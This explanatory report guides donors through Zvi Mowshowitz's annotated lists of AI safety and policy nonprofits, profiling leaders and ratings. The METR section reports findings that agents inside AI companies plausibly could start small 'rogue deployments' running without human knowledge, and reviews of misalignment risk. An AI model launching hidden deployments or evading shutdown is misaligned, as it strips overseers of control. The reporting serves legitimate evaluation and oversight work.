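# Heads of the nonprofits reviewed in Zvi Mowshowitz's Big Nonprofits Posts

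## How to read an entry in the Big Nonprofits Posts

The Big Nonprofits Posts are two long, annotated lists of charities that Zvi Mowshowitz published on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase: *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). Anonymous donors fund him to write full time, mostly about AI. He published no 2026 edition, and wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had not had time to renew the list. Most of the organizations work on AI safety or AI policy, but others work on pandemic preparedness, food supplies after a nuclear war, or charter cities. Each entry has a few labeled fields, including one that names whoever runs the organization, and a comment that ranges from one sentence to a dozen paragraphs.

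The lists grew out of Mowshowitz's work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant program that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn created largely to avoid making donation decisions himself. Mowshowitz explains that this spared Tallinn from worrying that everyone he talked to was after a grant. Recommenders read the applications and judge how much each applicant should receive. Mowshowitz was one in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2021 he struggled to find applicants worth funding. In 2024 SFF received more than twice as many applications, the quality was higher, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. By 2025 many of the good applicants were outgrowing what SFF could give. Mowshowitz writes that he had no great places to point donors who wanted to help AI go well until the 2024 round, after which he had dozens.

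### How SFF turns opinions into grants

The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses its S-process, short for "simulation process". An applicant first asks for a Speculation Grant, an award ahead of the main round; approval guarantees that the recommenders can evaluate the application. Each recommender then gives each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars the applicant already has. The recommenders debate and redraw their curves. Tallinn also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values deferring to them. Software simulates many ways to delegate the money, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

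In this invented and much simplified example of the process, a funder has $300,000 to give out, $100,000 at a time. Two recommenders, A and B, have scored the value of each dollar given to a policy group and to a training program.

| Invented scores | Policy group, first $100,000 | Policy group, second $100,000 | Training program, first $100,000 | Training program, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
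| A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The funder lets A place the first slice, and A picks the policy group (10 versus 5). B places the second and picks the training program, which B scores at 8, versus 1 for giving the policy group more. If A places the third slice, the policy group ends up with $200,000 and the training program with $100,000. If B places it, the totals are reversed. The recommenders' scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much the funder trusts each of them.

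The size of an SFF grant is poor evidence of what any one recommender thought. In each of the last two rounds Mowshowitz describes, there were twelve recommenders, six in a Main Track and three each in a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. He was in the Freedom Track both times. A simulated extra recommender averaged everyone's curves, and each applicant's total is the sum of its picks and those of the three tracks. SFF publishes the breakdown by track but not by person. In 2025, for example, the Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 that SFF recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to AI progress. Mowshowitz shared that track with two others, one of them anonymous, so the figure doesn't show what he alone thought. Most of the sum was also a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if outside donors give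 as well, and the 2025 algorithm favored applicants who accepted matching pledges.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19.01 million in grants in 2024, including $3.29 million from its Freedom Track, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A year later the total rose to $34.33 million and the Freedom Track's share to $13.99 million. SFF and another program, Lightspeed Grants, have together moved more than $100 million with this family of software, according to Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that opens it to other funders.

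### The fields, in a sensible reading order

Each entry lists the organization's focus, leader, funding needed and confidence level, followed by a comment. Donors do better to read the funding figure last, because it goes out of date fastest.

The **Focus** line describes what the organization does, or at least the part of its work that Mowshowitz looked at. For example, he considered the Foresight Institute only for its AI grants, because the application was not about its other activities. The Effective Institutions Project has two entries in 2025, one for its own initiatives and one for its advice to donors, and he had not reviewed the advice.

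**Leader** helps identify the organization. Names in this field are easy to confuse, so Mowshowitz gives the leader's name as a "safety check" that he and the donor have the same organization in mind. Some readers will also know the person. In 2024 he listed Safer AI, which works on safety specifications and European AI policy, and three entries later he mistakenly listed the Safe AI Forum, which runs conferences, as "Safer AI Forum". Readers can tell the two apart by their leaders, Simeon Campos at Safer AI and Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk at the Safe AI Forum.

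The field is less reliable as a guide to who is in charge. Mowshowitz says it will "sometimes accidentally be whoever was in charge of fundraising", and he does not mark those cases. The 2025 list probably contains one, since he names Moritz von Knebel as leader of the Institute for Law and AI. Later in the list, under "Institute for Law and AI Risk", he names Christoph Winter as leader and von Knebel as the contact, with an email address at the first institute's domain. Readers who want to judge an organization by its head can first check who that is on the organization's staff page.

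**Confidence level** is High, Medium or Low. High means that Mowshowitz has enough information to be confident the organization is at least a good pick. Medium and Low mean that he is less sure the choice is wise and that the donor should do more research. Even Low is a favorable rating, since most organizations would not come near the list. The level reflects both how good the group seemed and how hard he had looked, and he warns that a lack of confidence is often purely due to a lack of time. In 2025 he also marked some groups down slightly just because his information was a year old.

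The 2024 post has 74 entries (33 High, 20 Medium, 21 Low), and the 2025 post has 83 (38 High, 18 Medium, 27 Low), which counts the Effective Institutions Project twice. High is the most common level, at a little under half of entries, so it distinguishes a group less than it might seem to. Mowshowitz was more selective in the tables of contents, where he bolded the groups he trusted most for a straightforward, modest donation.

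Between the two posts, seven organizations rose by at least one level and six fell. A drop does not necessarily reflect on the person in charge. The Safe AI Forum fell from Medium to Low, though Mowshowitz's comment on it was identical in both years. One of its two named leaders changed between the posts, but Mowshowitz does not mention this, and stale information is at least as likely to have caused the drop.

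The **comment** contains the evidence, and when it conflicts with a field, the comment is usually the better guide. For example, the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how governments could pause AI development, has Medium in its 2025 confidence field. But Mowshowitz writes in the comment that he has "bumped them down to low confidence", because its track record and his earlier research had become less relevant. The 2024 entry was also Medium, so he most likely forgot to change the field. Using the comment's rating changes the 2025 tally to 17 Medium and 28 Low.

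**Funding needed** gives a rough size for the gap:

| Value | Definition |
|---|---|
| Low | Less than about $250,000 would likely fund the organization fully |
| Medium | Between about $250,000 and $2 million could plausibly fund it fully |
| High | It could probably make good use of more than about $2 million |

A few entries have "None" instead of a level such as "High." The number of Highs rose from 16 to 32 as organizations set out to grow and Mowshowitz kept the same thresholds. He gave a High only where he was confident the group could absorb more funding after its SFF grant. He advises large donors to check with the organization, since the figures may be out of date by the time they read them.

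A reader objected under the 2025 post that the "Funding Needed" label is misleading. If $200,000 would save a small group from shutting down for lack of donations, its entry is marked "Funding Needed: Low", and someone skimming will conclude that it doesn't need the money. The reader described the threshold as a limit on the total budget, but the definitions concern the money needed to fill the funding gap. The objection still holds, because the two amounts are the same for a group with nothing in the bank. None of the three definitions takes into account how soon the money will run out.

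The 2025 list labels the funding needed by AI Lab Watch, a site that scores the safety record of AI companies, as Low, and the comment explains that its founder was not accepting funding. A group a week from closing could have the same label. Donors can also sort the website version of the list by funding needed, which makes it even easier to mistake the label for a measure of urgency. Mowshowitz puts what he knows about urgency in the comments, as when he notes that the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's research program has money for now but only a limited runway.

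### Who is on the lists, and who is missing

Applying to SFF was not required for inclusion and did not guarantee it. Most 2024 applicants were left out, and the 2025 post includes some organizations that applied in neither year.

Mowshowitz looked hardest at the areas he prioritized. His top priorities were groups that influence AI companies and governments, and research outside the mainstream, such as agent foundations, which tries to solve the mathematics of a controllable AI instead of relying on today's large language models. He put training programs and other support for the field last because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other donors to favor training anyway. He gave nothing to regranters, organizations that take donations and pass them on as grants, because as a recommender he could send money straight to the groups doing the work. Some regranters still have a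 High or Medium level because the levels are for outside donors, and he thinks a regranter is a reasonable choice for someone who is giving a small sum and doesn't want to do research.

Mowshowitz also lacked the time to seriously investigate every promising application, even though he worked well over the required hours in both rounds, so he relied on heuristics. He writes that readers should assume no group got the attention a large donation calls for unless he already knew the group from elsewhere.

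Readers can infer very little from a group's absence from the lists. Mowshowitz may not know the group or may not have got to it. He left out several groups at their request. He also omits an organization without comment if he thinks it is a poor use of money even within its own field, or if he expects that sharing his full opinion would not help it. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. Epoch AI, a well-known research group that studies trends in AI, and its head, Jaime Sevilla, appear in neither post, but readers can't conclude anything about either from that. Six organizations from the 2024 list, including Pause AI and the Center for AI Policy, are missing from the 2025 list, and he gives no reason for any of these omissions.

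Mowshowitz leaves some organizations out without saying so, which skews the published entries toward the favorable. He says he gives his full opinion of every organization he lists, but he probably wouldn't list one whose leader he thought was really bad at the job, so a lukewarm comment is close to the harshest criticism in the posts.

### What he tells donors to do

Mowshowitz does not want anyone to copy his choices. He thinks donors should start from their own theory of impact, a view of what matters and which actions would help, and fund only people who advance good changes effectively by that standard. He stresses this most for policy advocacy, where a group he admires may be working for a law the donor thinks harmful. He says donors should do more research when the amount is large for them, but the need for research should not stop anyone from giving a little.

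Mowshowitz thinks the best gifts come from local knowledge, because of adverse selection. Opportunities that look excellent to everybody have probably been funded already, so the ones still in plain view tend to be those other funders passed over. A donor who personally knows a good researcher nobody has heard of is in a better position, because that donor knows the researcher lacks funding due to obscurity rather than poor work.

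Mowshowitz's other main warning is against thinking only on the margin, which means asking only what one more dollar would do. If donors fund only work that would otherwise stop, they reward organizations for putting their best projects at risk and penalize those that run lean and protect their core work. He tells donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" to stop. A scale of need that leaves out urgency is at least consistent with that view, though it doesn't help a small group that is about to close.

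He also wants donors to pay for work already done. He would give people with exceptional past work more leeway than their next proposal would earn by itself, and have donors presume that someone they trust has reasons for choosing their next project. This advice is more about people than organizations. An organization's record under one head is a weaker reason to fund it under another, so it matters whether the name in the leader field is right.

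## Judging the heads of policy and advocacy groups

Policy and advocacy groups try to change what governments and AI companies do. Some draft bills or brief officials, and others poll voters or campaign in public. Outsiders can rarely tell which groups succeed, because several usually push for the same change and the officials who make it seldom explain whose advice they took. So Mowshowitz bets on people, and in this category he prefers leaders who have already made useful contacts and gotten results from them. He writes that small groups can do a lot if they know where to go, while big ones can be largely a waste. He thinks most think tanks on most topics are a waste even for donors who believe in the cause.

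The table lists thirteen policy and advocacy groups, with the leaders and confidence levels from the two posts. The later names date from 2025 and may no longer be current.

| Organization | Leader, 2024 post | Leader, 2025 post | Confidence, 2024 | Confidence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Dan Hendrycks | Dan Hendrycks | High | High |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Malo Bourgon, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Malo Bourgon, Eliezer Yudkowsky | High | High |
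| Pause AI | Holly Elmore (US), Joep Meindertsma (Global) | Not listed | Medium | Not listed |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Grace Meyer | Zach Graves | High | High |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Peter Wildeford | Peter Wildeford | Medium | High |
| Encode | Sneha Revanur | Sneha Revanur | High | High |
| The Future Society | Nicolas Moës | Nicolas Moës | High | High |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | Nick Beckstead | Not listed | High |
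| AI Policy Institute | Daniel Colson | Daniel Colson | High | High |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Angus Mercer | Angus Mercer | Medium | Low |
| Effective Institutions Project | Ian David Moss | Ian David Moss | High | High |
| Center for AI Policy | Jason Green-Lowe | Not listed | High | Not listed |
| Safer AI | Simeon Campos | Henry Papadatos | High | Low |

Nine of the twelve groups listed in 2024 were rated High, as were nine of the eleven listed in 2025. Donors can't use the rating level to rank these leaders, so they have to look at the reasons for each rating.

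### Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research and advocacy, and its 501(c)(4) arm, the CAIS Action Fund, does political work. Mowshowitz names Dan Hendrycks as the leader of both, and Hendrycks still ran CAIS in November 2026. According to CAIS's *Research Projects* page, its researchers focus on "high-consequence, societal-scale risks posed by AI" and do not pursue safety gains that come from making models generally more capable.

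The case for Hendrycks starts with two public efforts. In 2023 CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk, one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. CAIS then backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Both houses passed the bill before the governor vetoed it in 2024, and Mowshowitz gives CAIS part of the credit for getting it that far. He also credits the group with policy work that isn't public, only some of which he knows about, and values its contacts and access. He advises donors who face no tax consequences to give to the Action Fund first.

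Mowshowitz likes that CAIS takes "a lot of big swings" and isn't afraid of looking foolish, even when an attempt doesn't fully work. Hendrycks took one at a New York Times conference on November 18, 2026, where he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years and it would now take "a more blunt intervention". Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak, who was on the same panel, objected that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

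*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out the same day. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about while using safety as a brand. CAIS led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), calls the signatories a "rare coalition". That seems fair, since they include Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI to advance faster. Few people could get both men to sign the same statement, which is some evidence of the ability to build connections that Mowshowitz looks for.

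Mowshowitz's rating predates these events by a year, and they weaken one of the reasons for it. The panel's moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier, so he has probably lost whatever influence those roles gave him. The loss may matter less in Washington, where Hendrycks says politicians can now discuss a pause openly. But a donor who liked CAIS for its work on SB 1047 should know that its head now wants something much stronger than that bill.

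### Leaders who want AI development to stop

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, was highly unlikely to progress fast enough. They dissolved their agent foundations team and now mostly urge major governments to agree on a halt, though research still takes up much of the budget. Mowshowitz calls this "not a good sign for the world" but accepts that it reflects their beliefs.

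Mowshowitz lists Malo Bourgon and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but not Nate Soares, as MIRI's leaders in both posts. Soares signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* as MIRI's president, so a donor judging MIRI by its leadership has three people to consider. Soares and Yudkowsky also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Mowshowitz considers at least a modest success on its own terms.

Mowshowitz strongly believes MIRI should have the money to fight for a better future however its leaders think best, even when he disagrees with them. He also tells donors to give "if and only if" MIRI's approach fits their own model and preferences. He probably means both that somebody should fund MIRI and that the funders should share its outlook. He vouches for what the leaders have accomplished but leaves donors to judge the merits of a halt.

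His support for Pause AI, which campaigns for a pause and holds street protests, was more limited. In 2024 Mowshowitz gave a single Medium to two groups, one in the United States under Holly Elmore and a global one under Joep Meindertsma. He didn't think a pause was "anything close to our first best policy at the moment", but he wanted people who did think so to say so openly. He disagreed with those who argued that they should keep quiet to avoid making everyone look foolish. He wrote that donors who agree with Pause AI should probably be excited to fund it, and that other donors have better options.

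Mowshowitz praises Elmore and Meindertsma for speaking up, but he mentions no law, vote or official that either of them influenced. By his own test for policy groups, his comment is therefore weak evidence about them. Donors also can't use it to distinguish Elmore's work from Meindertsma's.

Pause AI is absent from the 2025 post, even though Mowshowitz had created a category for groups working toward a pause or a strong treaty, which included MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory. He had raised the bar for inclusion because the post was already very long, and that alone could explain the absence.

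*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an ongoing debate among safety advocates over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Donors who favor keeping responsible developers in the lead would undermine that strategy by funding MIRI or Pause AI, however able those groups' leaders are.

### Zach Graves, Foundation for American Innovation

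The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology think tank on the political right. Mowshowitz named Grace Meyer as its leader in 2024 and Zach Graves in 2025, without mentioning a change. Either FAI got a new head or one of the two is a fundraiser. His rating was High both times and hardly depends on who leads FAI, because his comments are mostly about two staff members, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball.

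Mowshowitz has argued with both Hammond and Ball. Hammond launched FAI's AI safety advocacy in 2023. He at first opposed SB 1047, then moved to what Mowshowitz interprets as neutrality after the bill was revised. Mowshowitz also disagreed strongly with some of Hammond's 95 theses on AI, though he agreed with more of them than not. He called Ball, who worked at the White House before joining FAI, "perhaps the most important opposer of SB 1047". He finds Ball sometimes careful and reasonable and sometimes infuriating, often in the same post.

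Mowshowitz backs FAI anyway, mainly because its people can speak to Republicans in their own language, which most people in AI safety find difficult. They have to influence AI policy from the right without being expelled from that coalition, so he expects them to strike a balance. He credits them with taking risks at key moments, as when Hammond opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks FAI is especially strong on compute governance, meaning rules about the chips that AI runs on. He also cites private reasons to believe that FAI has been effective.

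It's a little strange that CAIS has a High partly for advancing SB 1047, while FAI had one when it employed Ball, who may have done the most to stop the bill, though he fought it before joining FAI. Mowshowitz can defend this because he isn't scoring positions. He thinks people can work together without agreeing on everything "so long as we all want good things", and he sees no good alternative to FAI on the right. Funding FAI is a reasonable bet for a donor who thinks AI policy needs Republican votes, but a poor one for a donor who thinks that defeating SB 1047 did lasting harm and that FAI's staff would do the same again. Mowshowitz's own rule for the second donor is not to fund people who advocate bad policy.

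FAI also promotes innovation outside AI. Mowshowitz approves of that work but advises donors who don't care about it to make sure their money goes where they want.

### Records a donor can check

Peter Wildeford's Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) writes papers for government officials and meets with them. In 2024 Mowshowitz had a lot of respect for Wildeford and thought IAPS had solid connections, including among Republicans. He rated it Medium because he had verified less of its impact than that of some similar groups he rated High. By 2025 Wildeford was doing more work on Substack and Twitter, which Mowshowitz found helpful and could "observe directly", and he raised the rating. Anyone can judge from these posts whether Wildeford understands the subject, but they're weaker evidence that officials act on his advice.

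Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute polls the public about AI. Mowshowitz worried that the wording of some earlier polls was slanted, but thinks the recent ones are about as neutral as anyone can expect from a pollster that is also an advocate. The institute worked on one poll about SB 1047 with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, and this guards against slanted questions better than a pollster's good intentions do. Critics point out that people hold their opinions on AI weakly and give them low priority. Mowshowitz agreed in 2025, but said someone still had to measure those opinions. The criticism is somewhat weaker now. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people cited other issues.

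Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards. Its High rating in 2024 rested mostly on a model bill that Mowshowitz had reviewed in depth. He found the bill very thoughtful, but considered its thresholds for computing power too low. He wanted a draft like it ready because Congress might do nothing until a catastrophe and then pass something in a hurry. The group isn't in the 2025 post, so donors have no later judgment of Green-Lowe from him, but they can still judge the bill for themselves.

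Sneha Revanur's Encode, formerly Encode Justice, organizes young activists. It used volunteers and very little money to help with SB 1047 and other efforts, and Mowshowitz thinks it has earned a professional budget. He worries that youth organizations tend to turn to left-wing causes, which for Encode could mean shifting its focus from catastrophic risk to AI ethics. In both posts, he considered that a risk worth taking.

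### Records a donor has to take on trust

Ian David Moss's Effective Institutions Project (EIP) looks for decisions where a little influence could make a big difference. Its 2025 plans centered on the concentration of power and unintended shifts of power from humans to AIs. Mowshowitz rates EIP High almost entirely because of things he has agreed not to disclose. He writes that he confirmed "some big wins", including better safety practices at a major AI company. For the parts EIP can talk about, he links to a write-up by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. He regrets allocating too little to EIP as an SFF recommender.

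Other ratings have a similar basis. Nick Beckstead's Secure AI Project wants AI companies to have public safety and security protocols. Mowshowitz has consulted for the group and collaborated with it, and he reports that it pays attention to detail and has gotten results, but doesn't name any. He cites unnamed "credible sources" for the view that Nicolas Moës's The Future Society got the EU AI Act's drafters to care about the most advanced general-purpose models at all. He adds that the group later helped improve the EU's Code of Practice for AI companies.

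Donors can't check most of this private evidence, which also tends to be favorable because groups are more likely to volunteer a success than a failure. Mowshowitz was also helping to hand out SFF's money, which gave applicants a reason to show him their best work. Even if all the evidence was true, it could have left him with too good an impression of the groups.

Mowshowitz relies on private evidence because policy work is so hard to judge by other means. An AI company that changes its practices after a quiet conversation may not want anyone to know about it. If donors counted only public wins, they would favor groups that are good at publicity. He also tells readers when his evidence is private, so they can discount it. These are fair reasons for his own confidence, but they give a reader who doesn't know him much less to go on.

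t's a fair defense of his own confidence, but it gives a reader who doesn't know him much less to go on.

If a donor ignores the private part of each comment, CAIS still has the Statement on AI Risk and SB 1047, and FAI has its work on chips and Hammond's stand against the moratorium. EIP has little besides the Founders Pledge write-up, and the Secure AI Project has nothing specific. Before making a large gift to EIP or the Secure AI Project, a donor could ask Moss or Beckstead for their own confidential account, or for someone in government or at an AI company who would confirm it.

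Mowshowitz did that kind of check on Angus Mercer's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks from AI and biology. It already had endorsements from the philosopher Toby Ord and two policy advisers. He also asked someone he trusted with experience in the UK government, who was a fan. Even so, he rated it Medium in 2024 and Low in 2025. He attributes the drop to the organization's size, its moderate requests, the change of government in Britain and doubts about how much Britain can affect other countries. Mercer can be held responsible for the moderate requests, but not for the change of government.

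### Safer AI after Simeon Campos

Safer AI fell from High to Low, the steepest drop in the table. Its focus and funding needed are the same in both posts, but its leader changed from Simeon Campos to Henry Papadatos.

In his 2024 entry, Mowshowitz wrote almost entirely about Campos. He had known Campos for a while and was impressed by his knowledge and his willingness to speak "truth to power". He also said Campos had good leverage during the EU AI Act negotiations and had done useful work in the background, some of which Mowshowitz knew about.

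Campos took the knowledge and the candor with him, and probably many of the contacts. Colleagues who worked on the AI Act may have stayed, but Mowshowitz doesn't mention any. Because the background work was private, outsiders can't tell how much of it depended on him.

In 2025 Mowshowitz still praised Campos's record, but reported that Campos was stepping down to start a company. Because this happened after the SFF round, he told donors that someone would need to reevaluate the group before any substantial donation. Mowshowitz wrote nothing about Papadatos. The Low reflects a lack of information about Safer AI under its new head, not a judgment of him.

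AI Standards Lab, which helps write AI safety standards, also replaced one of its two named leaders between the posts, but it rose from Medium to High. Mowshowitz notes that some of the lab's work has been officially incorporated, which remains true whoever runs it. A donor considering Safer AI would want similar evidence from after Campos left, such as a standard or a change to EU rules that the staff can show they worked on under Papadatos.

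## Judging the heads of research and forecasting groups

Research groups publish most of their work, so donors could judge the people who run them by reading it, but few donors can follow the papers. Mowshowitz writes that he is himself ["not so great at evaluating papers directly"]. He also examined these groups less closely. In the 2024 round he had limited SFF money to direct and decided not to prioritize technical research, partly because other funders can easily see what it is for.

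Some of Mowshowitz's ratings still come from things he saw or used himself. Others rest mainly on what researchers told him, so they depend heavily on who those researchers were. The table gives the leaders and confidence levels from the two posts. The METR staff profiles *Beth Barnes* and *Chris Painter* still list Barnes as chief executive and Painter as president. The other names in the 2025 column are a year old.

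| Organization | Leader, 2024 post | Leader, 2025 post | Confidence, 2024 | Confidence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes, Emma Abele, Chris Painter, Kit Harris | Beth Barnes, Chris Painter | High | High |
| Palisade Research | Jeffrey Ladish | Jeffrey Ladish | High | High |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo, with Eli Lifland | Daniel Kokotajlo, with Eli Lifland | High | High |
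| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | Marius Hobbhahn | High | High |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | Adam Gleave | Medium | Medium |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Low | Medium |
| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland | Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden | High | High |
| Simplex | Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | High | High |
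| Orthogonal | Tamsin Leake | Tamsin Leake | High | High |

### Beth Barnes, METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It aims to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of such systems, and to publish the evidence early enough for people to act on it. Barnes founded the group after working on forecasting deep learning progress at DeepMind and on alignment at OpenAI.

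In 2024, Mowshowitz called METR "the gold standard" for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A year later he added that its information had been invaluable. He writes about AI full time, so he is presumably speaking as a user of METR's results, and he can judge whether they help him without being a technical researcher.

Donors can now look at METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in spring 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected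 sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

That October, Barnes co-wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, though mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. The criticism is good evidence of Barnes's independence, because an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have left it out.

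About two weeks later METR published two more pieces on Anthropic, for which it had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see.

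The critic SE Gyges disputes that trust. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff for the job, isn't independent enough, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

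METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free model access from them. These rules deal with money better than with friendship, and Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. A donor can still value an evaluator without that authority if it criticizes the company when it should, as Barnes did in October.

The "gold standard" also belongs to a young field. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, including Barnes, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

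### METR's need for money

In 2024 Mowshowitz listed METR's funding needed as "None Whatsoever", because it had just received major funding. In 2025 he changed this to High, meaning METR could probably make good use of more than $2 million. His confidence level was High both times, and so was his opinion of the work.

In 2024, it would have been a mistake to read "None" as a mark against METR, and a donor who looked only at the confidence level might have given METR money it didn't need.

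Barnes gave a reason for the new need in a fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, and it doesn't reflect badly on her. METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and money limited its hiring because AI companies were offering high pay.

The funding level changed for five of the nine groups, but their confidence levels stayed the same. Only Transluce's confidence level changed, and its funding level was the same both times.

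METR was still asking for donations in December 2026, but its *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In her older post, Barnes had been open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule partly addresses the concerns of critics like Gyges. It also excludes donors Mowshowitz had in mind. He thought AI company employees were especially well placed to judge technical research, and he expected many at OpenAI and Anthropic to have money to give soon.

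METR is a 501(c)(3). The funding levels for the other eight groups date from 2025, so before giving, a donor should ask whether the group is still a nonprofit and still takes donations.

### Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade Research

Palisade Research builds demonstrations that show decision makers what AI systems can do and how people could lose control of them. Mowshowitz favors this approach because he finds he has to be as concrete as possible when he talks to people in national security, or to others close to power who don't follow AI closely.

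In 2024 that was most of Mowshowitz's case. He called the approach understudied and said Ladish was a good person to carry it out, but didn't mention having seen a demonstration. By 2025 he had seen several and came away "feeling that they have mattered". He kept his confidence level at High and raised the funding needed from Medium to High.

This evidence is first-hand but only an impression. Mowshowitz doesn't name an official who changed position or a decision that went differently. He was impressed by a demo from CivAI, another maker of AI demonstrations, but rated the group Medium and worried that demos of near-term threats could draw attention to the wrong problem. That worry applies less to Ladish because Palisade's stated focus includes loss of control. Donors can check for themselves by asking Ladish for a demonstration, which should make sense without technical training if it is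 any good.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project puts forecasting first, then research on governance, then work with policymakers. Mowshowitz wanted to fund it more than any other 2024 applicant where he had no conflict of interest. He felt that way before he played the group's tabletop exercise, a war game about how advanced AI might arrive. He has since played it several times and become more confident.

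Mowshowitz also credits Kokotajlo for how he left OpenAI. The company had pressed departing employees to promise not to disparage it, with their equity at stake. Kokotajlo refused, giving up what looked like most of his net worth to keep his right to speak. Mowshowitz says this led to others from OpenAI being able to speak too, and considers it a very strong reason to reward Kokotajlo for past work.

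Six months after OpenAI dropped the terms, a reader of the 2024 post asked whether Kokotajlo or anyone else had said anything important, apart from revealing that the terms existed. Neither of Mowshowitz's entries names such a disclosure. One possible reason is that former employees released from a promise not to disparage OpenAI could criticize it, but still had a separate duty to keep company secrets confidential.

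Kokotajlo used his freedom largely to forecast. His group published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Mowshowitz reports that the US Vice President read it and took it seriously, and he thinks it has greatly improved the public debate. The reader's question is a fair challenge to anyone who expected many revelations, but it does little to weaken the case for Kokotajlo, because he accepted the loss before he could know whether anyone would listen.

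Forecasters should also be accurate, which Mowshowitz's entry doesn't discuss. He praises *AI 2027* for who read it and what it did for the debate, but a scenario can succeed at both and still be wrong. *AI 2027* gives dates, so donors can compare its account of 2026 with what happened. They can also compare the scenario with outside measurements, such as METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

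In 2025 the group needed no money, thanks to private donations and an SFF grant. A year earlier, Mowshowitz had mistakenly listed it as "The Scenario Project", and a reader who wanted to donate couldn't find it. He had listed the correct leader, which is meant to help readers catch this kind of mistake.

### Timaeus, Simplex and the value of a named endorser

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model does by working out what happens inside it. Mowshowitz likes that the work clearly deals with something real, but worries that people will come to think interpretability is all they need. He rates two interpretability groups High, relying on other people's judgment for both.

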